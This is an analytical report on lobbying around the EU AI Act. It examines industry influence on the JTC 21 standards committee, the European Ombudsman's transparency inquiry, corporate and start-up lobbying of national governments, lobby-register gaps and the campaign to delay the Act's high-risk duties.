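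The two counts may differ less than they appear to. If consultants described themselves as independent, they would be counted as non-business. Reclassifying the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would cut the business share from 55% to 38%. Small Business Standards is also hard to classify. It represents firms, but ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists it under civil society. Outsiders cannot tell which count is more accurate without knowing each expert's employer and, for consultants, their clients.

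The sample supports the claim that business has a majority better than it supports the claim that Big Tech dominates. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for US corporations, roughly as many as came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four current employees each and Amazon had two, while most European companies had one.

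*Bias baked in* reports, based on interviews, that large companies gain more influence than these numbers indicate. A multinational can join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch, and so place employees in several delegations. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to make similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, recalled employees of one company defending each other's comments from different national delegations. Speakers at the meetings were identified only by name and country.

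Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, explained why expertise and self-interest are hard to separate. Drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the discussion. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. The policy may well be the best draft available, but other participants can judge it better if they know whose it is.

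### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about AI standards reached the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The group wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which would make the standards committee's membership and minutes public and require consultants to declare their clients.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In it, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She thought this hard to reconcile with two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024),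 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the results. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. JTC 21's chair had said that global companies wanted European standards as close as possible to international ones. But the Commission had ruled that an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, could not be used to meet the AI Act's quality management duty, because the standard deals with risks to the organisation and the Act with risks to people. This is good evidence that the Commission does more than approve whatever it receives.

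The Commission's case for confidentiality was weaker. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing those would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The public can comment on a finished draft through the national standards bodies before the final vote, but by then the experts have made most of the choices. A commercial interest in selling documents is also no obvious reason to withhold a list of their authors.

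The Commission also said it could not supply such a list. The internal platform showed which national body had appointed each expert, but not who employed them. The officials monitoring the committee therefore had no official record of how many members worked for the companies they would regulate.

The Commission objected to copying the expert-group rules because experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that requirement to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers and their knowledge. This is a fair objection to a strict conflict rule, although registered lobbyists can already hold certain seats on expert groups. It does not apply to publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's only comment on publishing them was that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

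Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was satisfied with much of the reply. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she said it had clarified how the Commission monitored the work and tried to include other interests. Transparency remained a problem, and the court had not decided whether the public interest in seeing finished standards extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

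The inquiry ended with a decision dated 25 November 2026, which the Ombudsman announced two days later. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to press the standards bodies for more openness, and suggested several ways to do so.

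The decision therefore supports the Commission's account of its oversight, and leaves it to the Commission to persuade CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations, to be more transparent. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an article for the technology policy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) writes that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on standardisation. Parliament and the Council could use the new regulation to require CEN and CENELEC to publish who takes part and whom they represent.

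Companies' engineers could stay on the committee even if consultations had to be recorded. Needing their knowledge does not in itself justify leaving a consultation unrecorded. Trade secrets or copyright may justify withholding a particular paper, but whoever wants to withhold it should have to show why.

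## Did lobbying change the law, and would a wider register have shown it?

The case for extending lobbying rules to national governments rests largely on events in the autumn of 2023. Parliament wanted binding duties for general-purpose AI models, which negotiators then called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted so firmly that Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Two start-ups building such models, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, were urging their governments to oppose these duties.

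A wider register would have been useful here if it had revealed contacts that mattered to the negotiations and the public did not know about, whether or not it showed that the lobbying worked. People can have good reason to know who is advising a minister even if the minister ignores the advice.

### Contacts in Paris and Berlin

Mistral was little more than two months old when its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). EU rules already covered that meeting, but not a dinner at the Élysée Palace to which President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state announce something based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign that the dinner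 shaped French policy on the AI Act, but the remarks it quotes from Polu do not mention the Act.

Cédric O, Mistral's main lobbyist, was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. He co-founded Mistral, held shares in it through his consultancy and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the transcript of a parliamentary hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). After he left office, France's ethics authority barred him for three years from lobbying or owning shares in the technology sector, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the lobbying ban more narrowly, as a ban on lobbying his former colleagues in government. Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position, PYMNTS reported.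 Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, denied the allegations and pointed to the authority's role in preventing conflicts of interest.

O told the hearing under oath in May 2026 that his views had not changed "one iota" since he was a minister. Critics had contrasted his lobbying with his 2022 remark that "we need more regulation". He answered that the provisions he opposed entered the negotiations only in September 2023. That date is wrong, since Parliament had adopted duties for foundation models that June. But he had left office before ChatGPT appeared, and a general remark about regulation does not show what he would have thought of rules for models.

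The German contacts are better documented. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat in August, where he met the whole government. LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI but not the models. Habeck made a similar argument in October, after French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives.

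Germany already had a binding lobby register when Aleph Alpha joined it on 17 August 2023. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023) names five lobbyists for the company and lists the "EU AI Act" among the subjects on which they approached ministries, the Chancellery and members of parliament. Anyone who looked could therefore have learned that the company was lobbying the government on the Act, but the entry contains no meetings, positions or spending. The stated reason for the missing figures is that no financial year had been completed, although the entry also confirms that annual accounts exist.

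France's register disclosed little more. It had nearly 3,500 registrants in 2024, according to *Interest representation and lobbying in France*, an overview by the law firm CMS. Registrants report their activities once a year, by subject and category of official, so readers cannot find the date of a meeting or the name of the minister. The rules cover the president's staff but not the president.

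Requiring registration alone would therefore have added almost nothing in Germany. A dated list of ministers' meetings would have been much more useful, because MEPs could have seen during the trilogue how often one company was meeting the government that opposed them. Germany has since tightened its law. Aleph Alpha's register entry of July 2026, published by the Deutscher Bundestag (2026), sets out what the company wants, including that the AI Act be applied uniformly across member states and with little bureaucracy.

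### The governments' own reasons

France and Germany might have opposed the duties without any lobbying. In April 2023, before the meetings with Aleph Alpha that LobbyControl counted, an internal memo in the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the media attention. A briefing paper published by FragDenStaat, a German freedom of information platform, attributes 73% of large AI models since 2017 to the United States and 15% to China. The paper also contrasts Microsoft's $10 billion investment with the €28 million in venture capital behind Aleph Alpha. A government that wanted a European rival to OpenAI had an obvious reason to oppose costly rules for such companies.

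Governments had also hesitated over these rules before Mistral existed. In December 2022 the Council agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the difficult decisions to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to an earlier lobbying campaign by large technology companies. If so, lobbying may have influenced even the governments' starting position.

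Industrial policy and lobbying can also work together. A minister who wants a national champion will meet its founder, who can explain which clause to oppose. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to compare the ministries' drafts from before and after such meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory cites no such drafts, yet its December 2023 statement *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* attributed the governments' "dramatic turnaround" to lobbying by Big Tech. Its evidence was mostly visits by chief executives and meetings with the Commission, which reveal little about why the German or French government took its position.

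Some relevant facts would have stayed hidden even with full disclosure of meetings. Mistral had argued that strict rules would make an independent European AI industry impossible. In February 2024, about two months after the deal on the Act, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The overlap does not prove this, since Mistral would have benefited from looser rules even without a partner. Registers list lobbyists' clients and funders, so they would not have shown a company that was still negotiating an investment.

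### The papers from Sweden

The most detailed evidence of what companies asked of governments comes from lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. The group published them in November 2023, during the trilogue. Google and Microsoft had sent position papers to member states. Meta had sent a 134-page copy of the negotiators' four-column table, in which it had filled the compromise column with its own wording for dozens of articles and added justifications.

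In a paper of 13 October 2023, which it called an "updated position", Microsoft asked for rules that focused "only on the most capable category of models". Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for "very capable" models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge. This is plausible, but Google had already asked in early September for rules on only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses, so Microsoft could have made a similar request without a leak. If Microsoft did have inside knowledge, it gained several days to send governments new wording while most other groups did not know the discussion had moved.

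No list of meetings would have revealed these papers, which make it possible to compare some of the companies' requests with the Act that resulted:

| Request in the papers | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft and Meta: no duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Providers must publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy |
| Google and Microsoft: transparency duties only for images, audio and video, or for deepfakes | Chatbots must make clear that users are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
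| Microsoft: no references to independent experts | Providers of the most advanced models must test them, but may do so themselves |
| Microsoft: "energy efficiency" instead of "environmental impact" | Providers must document a model's energy use, but not its wider environmental impact |
| Google: no special tier for advanced models | The most advanced models have extra duties |

The companies lost on copyright, chatbots and the special tier, and did better on outside checks and the environment. France, Germany and Italy did not get everything they wanted either, because the Act includes binding duties for models. But most models have only transparency and copyright duties. Stricter duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, apply mainly to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above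 that threshold.

The start-ups seemed satisfied. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final text "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said a lot of work had brought "significant improvements on the finish line". O was less pleased, and told the Assemblée nationale in 2026 that regulating models by their power made no sense. Some independent observers had feared a worse result. At a Science Media Center (2023) press briefing on 7 December 2023, the law professor Philipp Hacker said the Act was in better shape than he had expected two days earlier, because negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models.

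### The Council's position on foreign lobbying

On 2 December 2026 member states agreed that lobbyists should have to disclose some of their contacts with national officials, but only if they act for governments outside the EU. This is the Council's position on a directive the Commission proposed in December 2023 to expose covert foreign influence. Parliament adopted its own position in November 2025, by 392 votes to 88 with 133 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The two institutions must now negotiate the final text.

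Under the Council's version, anyone who lobbies on behalf of a non-EU government would register in the EU country where they are established. That country would use its register to notify the other member states where the lobbyist plans to work, and the public could see key parts of the entry. The member state whose officials are lobbied would monitor and enforce the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026). The Council also removed the proposal's upper limits on penalties. Each country would set its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and could add stricter transparency rules under certain conditions.

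The directive does not cover ordinary corporate lobbying because of how the Commission defined a "third country entity". The term covers governments and public authorities outside the European Economic Area, and bodies whose actions can be attributed to them, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)637* sets out. The Council kept this scope. A consultancy that the US government paid to lobby a German minister would have to register. Meta would not have to register to lobby the same minister for itself, because being based in the United States does not make its actions attributable to the US government. The directive would not cover Mistral's lobbying in Paris either.

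Governments' own diplomacy is also exempt. In August 2023 the US government sent European policymakers suggested edits to the AI Act. Under one of them, outside experts who check foundation models would "need only be 'sufficiently' independent". The directive would not have required the US government to register for this.

The Council's position still weakens one objection to a wider register. The proposal counts national, regional and local officials as public officials, so governments have accepted in principle that an EU law can require disclosure about people who lobby their own ministries. The Commission based the proposal on the EU's power to regulate the single market, which does not require unanimity in the Council. It is less clear that the same power could support a register of all corporate lobbying, because the proposal treats lobbying as a paid service or something comparable,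 and that description fits lobbying by a company's own staff less well.

### The campaign to delay the AI Act

The delay of the AI Act is a better test of whether lobbying changed the outcome, because companies made their main request in public. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2025 Mistral, Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and other European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, in an open letter described in MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*. The Commission at first ruled out a pause.

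In November 2025 the Commission changed course and proposed, in the Digital Omnibus, delaying the high-risk duties until standards and other guidance were ready. The duties would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Parliament and the Council turned these deadlines into fixed dates in the text adopted in 2026.

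According to the Business and Human Rights Centre, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package with lobbyists' demands in January 2026 and argued that the package was largely the result of lobbying by large technology companies and their associations. Such a comparison measures what political scientists call "preference attainment", or how far an outcome matches what a group wanted. The weakness of this measure is that a group can get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to its lobbying.

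One change shows how hard it is to tell whether lobbying changed the law. The 2024 Act lets providers decide that a system used in a sensitive area is not high-risk, but they must then list it in a public database. Parliament's legal service had criticised letting providers make this decision because it left them "wide room". In 2023 Microsoft had wanted companies to keep such assessments to themselves and show them to authorities only on request. The Commission proposed almost exactly that two years later. Microsoft may have persuaded it, but the Commission was also trying to cut paperwork across many laws, and a duty to register systems that are supposedly not high-risk was easy to cut. Parliament and the Council then restored the duty, so Microsoft's position did not become law even though the Commission's proposal closely matched it.

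The delay had other plausible causes. The standards were badly late, and without the delay companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready. Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness shaped the Commission's agenda, called in September 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules. Donald Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to US companies. Competitiveness concerns and US pressure are more likely reasons than late standards for permanent cuts to the rules, since late standards better explain a delay.

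These causes partly overlap with lobbying. Companies lobby Washington as well as Brussels, and their complaints about compliance costs are part of the evidence for the competitiveness agenda. They also help write the standards whose lateness justified the delay. But the Commission might well have proposed some delay even if no technology company had asked for one.

People in the industry also wanted different things. O, who now runs a company that sells AI educational products to parents, told the Assemblée nationale that he regretted the delay of the high-risk duties, particularly those that protect children, although the duties were not good for his business. Mensch told the same inquiry a day earlier that new rules tend to favour US companies because they have far more lobbyists in Brussels and "win the game", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He has an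 interest in fewer rules, and his own company's lobbying had some success in 2023, but his complaint resembles the watchdogs' argument that the largest lobbyists have an unfair advantage.

### Copied wording and the AI envoy

Copied wording is stronger evidence of influence than a matching demand, because two people can independently decide that a rule should start later but are unlikely to write a detailed exception in the same words. In April 2026 journalists reported that EU rules on data centres contained a clause almost identical to wording Microsoft had proposed. The clause keeps environmental data about individual data centres confidential. It is not part of the AI Act, but it limits what the public can learn about the energy and water that AI uses.

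The match suggests that the drafters probably received the company's text and used it. They might have protected the data anyway, in their own words. Finding out would require earlier drafts and the officials' reasons for changing them. Researchers also need the lobbyist's paper to notice the copying. With Meta's table, they can run the same check on the AI Act, article by article.

Influence can also come through an appointment. The Ombudsman is examining the selection of the special envoy for industrial AI, who chairs Siemens, the German engineering company. Siemens had a stake in the dispute over the Act, and its chief executive, Roland Busch, publicly called in July 2025 for the EU to revise its AI rules. The Commission may have wanted the chair for his industrial experience, and an open inquiry is not a finding against either of them. A lobby register does not cover an adviser's own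 interests, so the safeguards that matter here are a public declaration of those interests and a rule on when the envoy must stand aside.
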